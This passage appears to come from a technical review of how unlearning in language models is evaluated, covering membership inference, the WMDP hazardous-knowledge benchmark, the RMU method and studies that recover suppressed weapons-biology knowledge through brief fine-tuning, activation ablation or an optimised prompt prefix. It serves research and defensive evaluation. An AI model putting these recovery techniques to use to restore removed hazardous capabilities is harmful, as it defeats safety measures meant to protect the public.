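With 256 combinations, the separate tallies contain only 30 independent numbers, so the first bound puts ρ at 17.2 per cent or more. The tallies did far worse in practice, with some wrong deletions producing 77.5 per cent of the response to the right one. They failed mainly because they discarded the pairing, and counting whole combinations reduced the figure to 0.4 per cent. The theorem sets a minimum requirement for one kind of score, and log n only doubles between a thousand targets and a million. Large language models have thousands of internal dimensions to record, so the theorem alone does not rule out testing many deletions.

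When a deletion request names several examples, a score can respond to the loss of one even if the rest remain. With 16 targets, Luo and colleagues tested whether a score for each pair of targets could keep its response to every wrong deletion below 25 per cent. This was possible for all 120 pairs when the wrong deletions shared no member with the request, but for none when they included deletions that had removed just one of the two. An evaluator who wants to confirm that a whole forget set has gone should therefore test against models that have lost only part of it.

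### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Outside such small tasks, the usual tool is the membership test. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) defines it as a game. One player trains a model, then picks an example from either inside or outside the training set, and the other player guesses which. The simplest strategy, due to Yeom and colleagues, is to treat a low loss as a sign that the example was in the training set. But a nursery rhyme or a standard legal notice will have a low loss in almost any language model, whether or not that copy was in the training data.

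The stronger strategy corrects for this with reference models. The tester trains many models of the same design, some with the text in question and some without, and records its score under each. She fits one normal curve to the scores from models that trained on the text and another to the rest. If the model under test gives the text a score s, she computes

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out),

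where N is the height of the normal curve with the given mean and variance. A value above 1 favours membership. This is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. Researchers usually summarise such a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

This takes a lot of computation for language models, because every reference model needs its own training run. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and one billion weights. For a model with 140 million weights and 7 million training texts, 128 reference models gave an AUC of 0.683. Using 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent, and it never reached 0.7. The AUC also stayed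 below 0.7 for every other model they trained with one pass over the standard amount of data, and was only 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion weights. Repetition made members easier to detect, and the AUC rose to 0.797 when the 140-million-weight model went through its training data ten times.

Verdicts on single texts were unstable. Hayes and colleagues estimated, for each training text, the probability that the test would correctly identify it as training data. For many texts this probability was close to one half, and its standard deviation averaged 0.143, so a different random seed could easily reverse the verdict. Even the most confident verdicts were often wrong, since 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores had not been in the training data.

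Other work finds the same instability. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the list of training examples flagged as vulnerable kept growing as the researchers repeated the training, with no sign of levelling off. Many examples were listed because of a single chance detection, and requiring between two and five detections shortened the list substantially. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that rebuilding the same test with new random seeds considerably changes which members it detects, except with the plain loss test, which needs no reference models. Two competent testers using the same method could therefore give opposite answers to someone who asks whether a model still shows traces of her text.

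Detecting a text's influence on a model is also different from extracting the text. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 correctly identified members and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of obtaining those tokens. A positive membership test is evidence against the retraining claim, but it doesn't establish that the model would ever output the text.

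### Pooling weak signals

A test that is barely better than guessing on one text can be reliable across thousands, just as enough tosses will reveal a slightly biased coin. Maini and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024 under the name dataset inference. The tester scores every text in a suspect collection and in a second collection that the model has certainly not seen, then checks whether the two average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

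The number of texts needed follows from the AUC. Assume that the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves with the same spread, and that the texts are independent. The gap between the two means, in standard deviations, is δ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUC of 0.52, δ is about 0.071. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level then detects the difference 80 per cent of the time if each collection contains

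n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 3,100 texts.

Small improvements in the test for single texts reduce that number quickly.

| AUC for a single text | Texts needed in each collection |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 12,500 |
| 0.52 | 3,100 |
| 0.55 | 500 |
| 0.60 | 120 |
| 0.68 | 36 |

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, tested this on real language models, the Pythia models, whose training data (a public dataset called the Pile) came with held-out portions from the same sources. They computed ten membership scores for each paragraph, including the loss and the loss relative to how well the text compresses, and combined them using weights learned from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. They then compared each collection's scores with those of texts known to be outside the training data.

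For scientific papers from arXiv and the model with 6.9 billion weights, the AUC was 0.501 for single sentences, 0.528 for paragraphs, 0.697 for whole papers and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers. The same normal assumption predicts that averaging m independent scores raises an AUC of A to Φ(√m · Φ⁻¹(A)). If each paper counts as one independent score with an AUC of 0.528, the predicted AUC for 500 papers is 0.94. For Wikipedia, the prediction is 0.90, and Puerto and colleagues measured 0.84. For the discussion site Hacker News, the prediction is 0.73, and they measured 0.71, though that measurement varied widely between runs. Pooling doesn't help when the individual scores carry no signal. On computer code from GitHub, where paragraph scores did no better than chance, collections of 500 documents gave an AUC of 0.497. Puerto and colleagues found that pooling becomes useful at an AUC of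 about 0.51 per paragraph.

Fine-tuning data are easier to detect than pretraining data because the set is smaller and each example affects the model more. With a model fine-tuned to answer questions step by step, Puerto and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.793 for single questions and 0.993 for groups of 20. If a developer added a dangerous skill by fine-tuning on a small set of examples and then tried to unlearn it, a pooled test would be much more likely to find what was left than if the examples had been pretraining data.

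To apply the method to unlearning, a developer would compare the forget set with similar unseen texts in both the original model and the unlearned one. If the test separates the two collections before unlearning but not after, the average trace has become too small for it to detect. If it fails both times, the developer has learned nothing about the unlearning. Even if the test succeeds before unlearning and fails after, some texts may not have been erased. If unlearning perfectly erased nine-tenths of the texts and left the rest untouched, the gap between the averages would shrink to a tenth of its original size. Detecting it would take a hundred times as many texts, or about 310,000 in each collection at an original AUC of 0.52.

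### Comparison sets that differ for other reasons

Pooling magnifies any systematic difference between the two collections, whether or not training caused it. Researchers often chose as non-members documents written after the model's training data ended. Such documents mention new people, events and products, so the model may predict them less accurately even if it never trained on the older ones. Puerto and colleagues recount how Duan, Das, Maini and their colleagues exposed this flaw. A simple classifier that counted words could tell the two groups apart without using the language model. When researchers instead divided documents from the same source at random, most of the apparent success at detecting training documents disappeared.

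If the two collections differ in style, pooling more texts makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a model was trained on none of the texts, but the difference in style alone gives an AUC of 0.52. With 3,100 texts in each collection, the test will wrongly indicate membership about 80 per cent of the time. With four times as many, a false positive is practically certain. A mismatch can also hide remaining influence if the unseen texts are easier for the model than the forget set would have been without training.

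In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built collections designed to prevent this. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose whole training set is public, so they could check that the supposed non-members shared few long phrases with it. They matched members and non-members in wording throughout, and in text quality and date where they could. A word-counting classifier then had an average AUC of 0.50, as it should for matched groups. The best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68. Results varied widely by kind of text. One of the two best tests averaged 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training, where curated mathematics problems were especially easy to detect. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42, so the error from a bad comparison set can be larger than the real signal.

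Correcting afterwards for surface differences between suspect and comparison texts is risky. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to separate the two sets of texts, then subtracted an estimate of how well surface differences alone would separate them. One result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but this ignored the uncertainty in the subtracted estimate, whose standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance variation in the test. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745. The corrected method also found nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, so the correction may have made real cases undetectable. The paper is a single-author preprint, but any correction estimated from data adds error that the significance test has to include.

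Braun prefers to prepare the comparison before training. If a developer splits a pool of texts at random, trains on one half and holds back the other, the halves can differ only by chance. Few published models come with such a held-back set, but a developer who expects to unlearn particular documents could easily create one.

### What one attacker for all examples misses

A well-matched comparison can still understate exposure if the tester applies one rule to every example. Suppose an image classifier labels an easy photograph correctly with 99 per cent confidence if it never trained on it, and with 90 per cent confidence if it trained on it and then unlearned it. For a hard photograph, the figures are 40 and 50 per cent. The average confidence is 69.5 per cent for unseen photographs and 70 per cent for unlearned ones, so a test of averages finds almost no difference. But an attacker who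 knows what score to expect for each photograph from a model that never saw it can tell that the easy one's score is too low and the hard one's is too high.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared the two kinds of attacker on image classifiers in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. They trained 256 models, each on a random half of 50,000 small pictures. From each model they unlearned 40 random selections of 200 pictures, all of one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method. For the population attacker, they fitted one rule to the model's outputs on half of the forgotten pictures and half of a set of unseen ones, then tested it on the rest. The per-example attacker, adapted from LiRA, fitted two normal curves for each picture, one for 128 models that had trained on the picture and unlearned it, and one for 128 that had never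 trained on it.

Without unlearning, both attackers were right over 78 per cent of the time. After unlearning by the two strongest methods, the population attacker's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The per-example attacker was significantly stronger and could easily distinguish many supposedly unlearned models from retrained ones. A developer using only the population attacker might have concluded that almost no trace of the pictures remained. Hayes and colleagues found a similar gap between the attackers on PaLM 2, a language model.

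The average also hid the fact that several methods made some forgotten pictures harder to detect and others easier. With two state-of-the-art methods, more than half of the training pictures that were meant to be kept became easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that a method forgets different examples at different rates, so any single stopping point is too early for some and too late for others. They tried a simple way to choose a stopping point for each example, but it did not solve the problem.

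An attacker who trains hundreds of models to find out about one picture may be unrealistic. Hayes and colleagues accept this but argue that privacy concerns the worst case, and that unlearning methods rarely come with a stated limit on the attacker. The objection is stronger for large language models, where even the developer may be unable to afford the reference models. Even then, the failure of the weaker population attacker shows only that one general rule does not work, and individual examples may remain exposed.

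Even the per-example attack averages over many rounds of training and unlearning. It can identify pictures that an unlearning method usually leaves exposed, but for one deployed model it gives only a probability.

### When one example matters less than chance

These difficulties arise because most single examples have a small effect. In the image experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the influence of one picture was usually too small to distinguish from the noise of training. They compared every training picture with every test picture, which made 250,000 pairs for photographs. For each condition they trained ten times and took five late snapshots from each run. They also tested quick approximations that estimate influence from a trained model without retraining. Some of these estimates looked much steadier than the influence itself. On handwritten digits with fresh starting weights, one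 approximation had an average p-value of 0.003, while retraining without the example gave 0.331. A developer who relied on the approximation might confidently name the training examples behind a dangerous answer, then find that retraining without them had no consistent effect.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) had already reported the same weakness. It compared influence scores for 200 test examples between models that differed only in their random starting weights. Every method it tested was extremely sensitive to those weights, including leaving an example out and retraining. The scores also depended on the order of the training data and the number of examples processed at a time.

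Averaging over many training runs can reveal a small effect, but it takes a lot of computation. Suppose leaving out one document changes the loss on a test question by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. By the formula used for pooled texts, a developer would need about 1,570 runs with the document and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the developer instead leaves out ten such documents and their effects add up, the change equals a full standard deviation, and about 16 runs on each side are enough, roughly a hundredth as many.

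The effects of removing examples one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them all, though. If the training data contain ten near-copies of a recipe, removing one may change nothing because the model learns it from the other nine, while removing all ten may eliminate the knowledge. Adding ten separate measurements would then badly underestimate the effect of the group. This matters for dangerous capabilities, which probably rest on many overlapping sources. To learn what those sources contribute together, a developer has to remove them all at once, though she will not learn what any one document did. This can go as far as training two otherwise identical models, one with a whole subject in its training data and one without.

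## Unlearning hazardous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark and tests that try to recover it

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions that developers can use to measure a model's hazardous knowledge, including what it knows about weapons biology. Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a language model might help an attacker at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions that the attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000.

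A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the WMDP questions cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Experts removed questions that seemed too sensitive, and two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question. WMDP is therefore a proxy, and Li and colleagues trust low scores more than high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

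The WMDP researchers checked whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge by using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the suppression extended beyond the published set. This evidence is limited because the same researchers wrote both sets and a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of up to nine points.

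### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. RMU trains one early layer to produce large, meaningless activations on hazardous text while keeping its activations on harmless text the same as before.

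Let h(t) be the activations for token t in the model being changed, and h₀(t) the activations for the same token in the original model. RMU minimises L, where

- L_forget = the mean of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set
- L_retain = the mean of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain set
- L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here u is a random direction chosen once before training, c sets how large the activations should become, and α sets how strongly the method protects harmless text. An earlier version steered activations towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues found that a random vector of the same size worked equally well, since later layers fail to process the activations properly mainly because of their size.

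Training adjusts only three layers, all early ones in Zephyr, which has 32. Any fact stored in the other 29 remains after unlearning, even if the disrupted activations keep the model from using it.

The biology forget set contains scientific papers that the question writers had drawn on, but not the questions. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles for the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology papers, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set.

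The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after RMU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Guessing would give 25 per cent on every test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

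Zephyr's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but its scores fell further in subjects close to the hazardous knowledge. Its virology score fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, about what guessing would give, and its computer security score fell from 65 to 45 per cent. Its college biology score fell by only about five points.

Li and colleagues argued that RMU does more than superficially hide knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also optimised prompts to try to get Yi to answer one question from each subject. This worked on the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

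Elsewhere in the paper they were more cautious. They wrote that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers, and they found that further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the score. They intended RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it as the last step before offering a model to the public. They claimed to solve the problem only for attackers who can prompt the model but don't have its weights.

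### Recovery after five or ten samples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, took the public RMU version of Zephyr and trained it a little further. They measured its accuracy on the biology questions at 64.4 per cent before unlearning and 29.9 per cent after it. Training on five samples from the forget set, which contains hazardous material, raised accuracy to 62.4 per cent. Training on ten samples from the biology retain set, which leaves out the hazardous topics, raised it to 61.6 per cent, which suggests that the recovery did not depend on the samples teaching the model the answers. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two experiments. For example, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, attribute the 62.4 per cent to five retain-set samples.

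Raw accuracy exaggerates what a model knows, because it gets about a quarter of the questions right by luck. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4. Rearranging gives

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75.

The original model then had the knowledge to answer about 53 per cent of the questions, the unlearned model 7 per cent, and the model trained on five more samples 50 per cent.

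Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on a Zephyr model unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO) and on one they trained to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives raw accuracy in per cent, with the corrected figure in brackets.

| Method | After suppression | After 5 forget-set samples | After 10 retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 (7) | 62.4 (50) | 61.6 (49) |
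| NPO | 29.5 (6) | 47.4 (30) | 52.7 (37) |
| Refusal training | 27.9 (4) | 57.3 (43) | 57.0 (43) |

RMU was easier to reverse here than refusal training, although it was meant to be safer because it would leave nothing to recover. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it lowered the MMLU score more, from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models regained their full score.

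The correction for guessing makes the crude assumption that the model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that knew no answers but could rule out two options on every question would score 50 per cent, which the formula would convert to knowing a third of the answers. The 7 per cent left after RMU is hard to interpret for the same reason. A score of 29.9 per cent on 1,273 questions is about four standard errors above chance, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the model may have kept partial knowledge or picked up clues from the wording of the options.

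The recovery itself is much harder to explain away, because most of the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. The rise from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent is about 414 more correct answers, and the five samples were abstracts of research papers, which could not have contained more than a few of those answers. The model also did not need to relearn how to answer multiple-choice questions, because it was already scoring 57.1 per cent on MMLU, which uses the same format.

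These averages do not show which facts survived. By the Fréchet inequality, scores of 64.4 and 62.4 per cent guarantee only that the two models were both right on at least 26.8 per cent of the questions. The true overlap is surely much larger, since the second model is a lightly altered copy of the first. But someone worried about a single dangerous fact would have to compare the answers question by question, and even then about one right answer in five would be a guess.

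Łucki and colleagues also recovered the score without changing any weights. When they cancelled one pattern of activity in each layer while the model answered, accuracy reached 64.7 per cent, as good as the original model's. They found those patterns by comparing the unlearned model with the original; without the original, they reached between 52.5 and 54.6 per cent. Placing a fixed string of text before each question raised accuracy to 53.9 per cent. This last result bears directly on the setting Li and colleagues designed RMU for, although Łucki and colleagues needed the model's weights to find the string. They explain that RMU adds noise to the activations when the model detects hazardous wording, so a prompt that avoids triggering the noise restores much of the score.

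### Training on some facts and testing others

Research papers and exam questions in the same field can share information in ways that are hard to trace. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by choosing facts that nobody could infer from one another. They unlearned all the facts, trained the model again on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If relearning the year of one event brings back the year of an unrelated event, the second year must still have been in the weights.

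They define removal in terms of information. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Call the answer Y, the weights before unlearning θ, and the weights after unlearning U(θ). The fact is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the answer. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the original model had learned that date, the unlearned weights should have come out the same, apart from the randomness of training. High accuracy on the held-back facts shows that the mutual information is well above zero. Low accuracy doesn't show that it is zero, because some other attack might have found more.

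Deeb and Roger built four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed, and random birthdays for invented people. Each time, they trained on 628 facts and tested on 157, and they ran everything twice with different test facts. Most experiments used a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. They compared RMU, gradient ascent combined with retain-set training, and training on wrong answers. For the main results, they chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent.

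Their main measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after the extra training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. Both models get the same training so that gains from practising the question format are not mistaken for recovered knowledge. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent for every method.

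That figure is a ratio of raw accuracies, so guessing inflates it. Suppose the original model scores 65 per cent. A model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still score 25 per cent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 38 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 57 per cent. After correcting both scores for guessing, the unlearned model would have about 80 per cent of the original's knowledge. So most of the knowledge was hidden, but in a case like this a fifth of it might have been removed.

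The methods may have removed so little because they also had to protect the rest of the model. Deeb and Roger tested this explanation on the historical dates by strengthening RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent. Accuracy on the held-back dates was still high after retraining, so even this damaged model had kept many of the dates.

The invented birthdays gave a different result. No model could know them beforehand, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning by RMU, the recovery rate was again high, but with the other two methods it was below 35 per cent. Since the original model cannot score more than 100 per cent, those unlearned models answered fewer than 35 per cent of the test questions correctly. Deeb and Roger also gave the same training to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2 per cent. The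 two methods had therefore left little knowledge that this test could detect.

They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove than facts from the original training. If that is right, benchmarks built on invented facts may make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge of weapons. However, they tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, and the results depended on the method.

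Retraining on some facts might also remove only a general habit of withholding, in which case the test would miss a model that hid each fact separately. To check, Deeb and Roger made a model that they knew contained the birthdays. They trained the first half of the layers on the birthdays until the model got 98 per cent right, then froze those layers and did the unlearning only in the second half. The model also had to keep answering questions about other invented people, so it had to hide some birthdays and not others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83 per cent. The test therefore works in at least one difficult case, though Deeb and Roger accept that it could still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

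### Whether the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues object that a recovery test may teach a model the knowledge it is meant to uncover. They demonstrated this with TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of 200 authors, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on questions it had not seen. Accuracy rose significantly, although the model had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover. Anyone who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have reported that the unlearning had failed.

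Some of the rise could come from practice in answering multiple-choice questions or from regularities in how the right options were written. The questions may also have overlapped. Feng and colleagues describe them as being about distinct people but do not say whether they kept each author's ten questions together. If they drew 500 of the 2,000 questions at random, about 94 per cent of the authors would have had at least one question in the training set, and one fact about an author can make another easier to guess.

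The objection has little force against Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays, because their control model learned almost nothing from the same kind of training. It has more force against their results on historical dates and WMDP questions, because they had no model that had never learned those facts. The argument there depends on how well they chose facts that reveal nothing about one another. Łucki and colleagues' model already answered multiple-choice questions on other subjects about as well as the original, and they used ten samples, whereas Feng and colleagues used at least 100.

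Feng and colleagues also argue that a prompt can contain the answers. The string that Łucki and colleagues placed before each question was about 100 tokens long. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it could carry up to 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Naming one option out of four takes two bits, so the right answers to 55 per cent of some 1,300 questions take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, which by this estimate would just fit in the string.

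In fact there is plenty of room. The string needs only to lift the model from guessing to 53.9 per cent, and it does not matter which questions the model gets right. A standard result in information theory gives the minimum number of bits per question as

log₂ 4 − H(e) − e·log₂ 3,

where e is the share of wrong answers and H(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). With e = 0.461 this is about 0.27 bits, or 350 bits for all 1,273 questions.

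But capacity is only an upper limit on what a string could hold, and this string could have got the answers only from the procedure used to fit it. Łucki and colleagues fitted it to six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and never used the other 1,267. The procedure had one indirect source of answers, because it compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, which knew many of them. But it made that comparison only on the same six questions, and it is hard to see how this could have passed on hundreds of unrelated facts. More likely, the string stops RMU from disrupting the activations, and the model then uses knowledge it already has.

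To support their view, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to fit a string to that model. When they placed the string before questions to the ordinary version of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge.

That conclusion does not carry over to the earlier result, because they had fitted the string to a model trained on the whole test, and Łucki and colleagues used no such model. The experiment also doesn't establish that the string carried any answers. The ordinary model may have been able to answer more questions than it did at first, and the string may simply have been a better prompt. Training the first model on scrambled answers would be a useful variation. If the string then pushed the ordinary model towards the scrambled answers,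 it must be carrying them.

Feng and colleagues' findings about scoring are more damaging. Researchers usually score WMDP by checking which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. When Feng and colleagues scored the text of the model's answer instead, the string that had given 53.9 per cent gave only 26.3 per cent. Further training showed a similar gap, especially for NPO models, which regained their scores by letter but not by text. Feng and colleagues therefore doubt that the model contains the information at all.

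Whether the difference matters depends on the claim being tested. If a model chooses the right letter twice as often as chance, and the prompt did not supply the information, the weights must have. The letter score is therefore good evidence that the knowledge was not removed. But a person who wants instructions needs text they can read and trust. Łucki and colleagues had also found that the strings that recovered the most right letters did not always restore readable answers, and that some strings produced fluent, confident answers that were wrong. An attacker may therefore gain less than the letter score suggests.

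### Small changes in the set-up

The prompt attack by Li and colleagues failed after 2,500 steps, but Łucki and colleagues later used a modified version of the same kind of attack that worked on most of the test. A failed attack may only mean that the tester chose the wrong variant, so testers need to try a wider range of attacks to show that a suppression method works than to show that it fails.

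The format of a question can also change the result. Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's words from the reply. Łucki and colleagues trained one refusal model with these markers, and it scored 28.7 per cent on the biology questions with the markers but 46.8 per cent without them. Another, trained without markers, scored 26.2 per cent without them and 38.2 per cent with them. A developer who tested each model only in its training format would have reported that both had been brought down nearly to chance. Łucki and colleagues then mixed the two formats in training, and the resulting scores were 27.9 per cent without markers and 30.0 per cent with them.

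Format affects recovery too. Feng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to unlearn one model and full papers to unlearn another, then tried to recover the lost knowledge in each model with both kinds of material. Recovery tended to take fewer samples when the material matched what had been used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know how a model was unlearned may therefore underestimate how easily its developer, or a well-informed attacker, could restore the knowledge.

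Some methods aim to make further training ineffective. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise on a model supplied by its inventors. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they raised the model's accuracy on the held-back facts to that of the original model after the same training. Łucki and colleagues write that another method, TAR, can stop some attacks of this kind but has no effect on others. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning means little unless the tester reports how many training settings they tried.

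When a model's true score is close to chance, the best result from many attempts to recover knowledge can overstate what the model knows. On 157 four-option questions, the score of a model that only guesses has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of many attempts will often reach 30 per cent or more by luck. The 31.2 per cent that Deeb and Roger reported for their control model was also the best of several settings, so it is a fair baseline for other results selected in the same way. Comparing those results with the theoretical 25 per cent would have suggested a trace of knowledge that probably wasn't there.

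### The control that separates recovery from teaching

To tell recovery from teaching, a tester needs a third model that never learned the facts, and she has to put it through the same test as the other two. Let a_O, a_U and a_N be the accuracies of the original, unlearned and never-trained models after the same extra training, with the same search over settings. The share of the knowledge that was hidden and recoverable is then

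r = (a_U − a_N) / (a_O − a_N).

If the unlearned model does no better than the one that never learned the facts, r is zero and any improvement came from the test. If it does as well as the original model, r is one. Guessing needs no separate correction, because a_N already includes lucky guesses, practice with the format and anything the training samples taught.

In Deeb and Roger's model with deliberately hidden birthdays, a_U was 83 per cent. If we use the 31.2 per cent from their control model and assume the original would have stayed at 98 per cent, r is about 0.78. The test therefore recovered roughly three-quarters of the hidden knowledge, which gives a rough idea of how much a similar test might miss elsewhere.

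Łucki and colleagues had no control model that had never learned the biology, but their main result hardly depends on one. If such a model's accuracy, a_N, is 25 per cent, and the original model's is taken as 64.4 per cent, their five abstracts give r = 0.95. Even if those abstracts could somehow have raised a_N to 45 per cent, r would still be 0.90. The control matters much more when recovery is partial. For NPO, where accuracy recovered only to 47.4 per cent, r is 0.57 if a_N is 25 per cent but only 0.21 if a_N is 43 per cent.

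The same control would settle the argument about prompts. A tester could use the same procedure and the same number of questions to fit a string to a model that never learned the subject, then score that model on the remaining questions. If the model stayed near chance, the string could not be supplying the answers.

Any model not trained on the invented facts can serve as a control for them. But researchers have to add invented facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts may be easier to remove than those learned in the original training. For real hazardous biology, the closest control is a model trained from scratch on filtered data, which requires a full training run.

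Skills are even harder to test. Deeb and Roger's design needs facts that cannot be inferred from one another, and they point out that nobody can divide an ability such as programming in that way. Practising one task makes a model better at the next, whether or not it ever had the skill. They therefore left skill-based questions out of their version of WMDP, so their results do not cover much of what would make a model useful for breaking into computer systems. Testing for a suppressed skill would require comparing how quickly the unlearned model and a model that never had the skill improve with the same practice.

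## Repeated sampling: estimating how often an unlearned model leaks

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it has a distribution of possible answers to each question. Most unlearning benchmarks test only one of these answers because they use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives the same answer every time. If an unlearned model states a forgotten fact in one of a thousand sampled answers, greedy decoding will normally miss it.

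Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) show in *Leak@k* how such a leak can begin with one unlikely token. They asked a model that was supposed to have forgotten a set of BBC news articles what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland, and drew 500 answers. The forgotten answer was £45.50. In the two answers behind their figures, the model gave the correct first digit a probability of only 18 per cent after writing the pound sign, but by the last digit the probability was 86 per cent.

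### From a leak rate to the chance of a leak

Let p be the probability that one answer leaks. One answer is clean with probability 1 − p, and k independent answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the probability p of a leak on each try is 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 63 per cent in 1,000 tries and 95 per cent in 3,000. The tries are independent if each starts a new conversation with the same prompt and settings, but not if they share a conversation, because the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt.

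The same formula gives a bound on p when a tester sees no leaks at all. Suppose she draws n answers and all are clean. With 95 per cent confidence she can reject any p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p she cannot reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 clean answers, the bound is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, by the same equation, another 1,000 answers would have a 5 per cent chance of all being clean. A clean test therefore cannot rule out a 95 per cent chance of at least one leak in the same number of further answers.

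That is the worst case the test allows, and the risk is probably lower. A tester who initially thought every value of p equally likely would now put the chance of a leak in the next 1,000 answers at about one half. But strong assurances require very large samples. To be 95 per cent confident that a million answers have less than a 5 per cent chance of containing a leak, she would need about 58 million clean answers.

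### Sampling a subject the model was meant to forget

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, used the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which also works when some answers leak. If S out of n answers leak, the limit is the leak probability p at which S or fewer leaks would occur with probability α. They drew 1,024 answers per question and set α to 0.01, so even a question with no leaks has an upper limit of 0.45 per cent.

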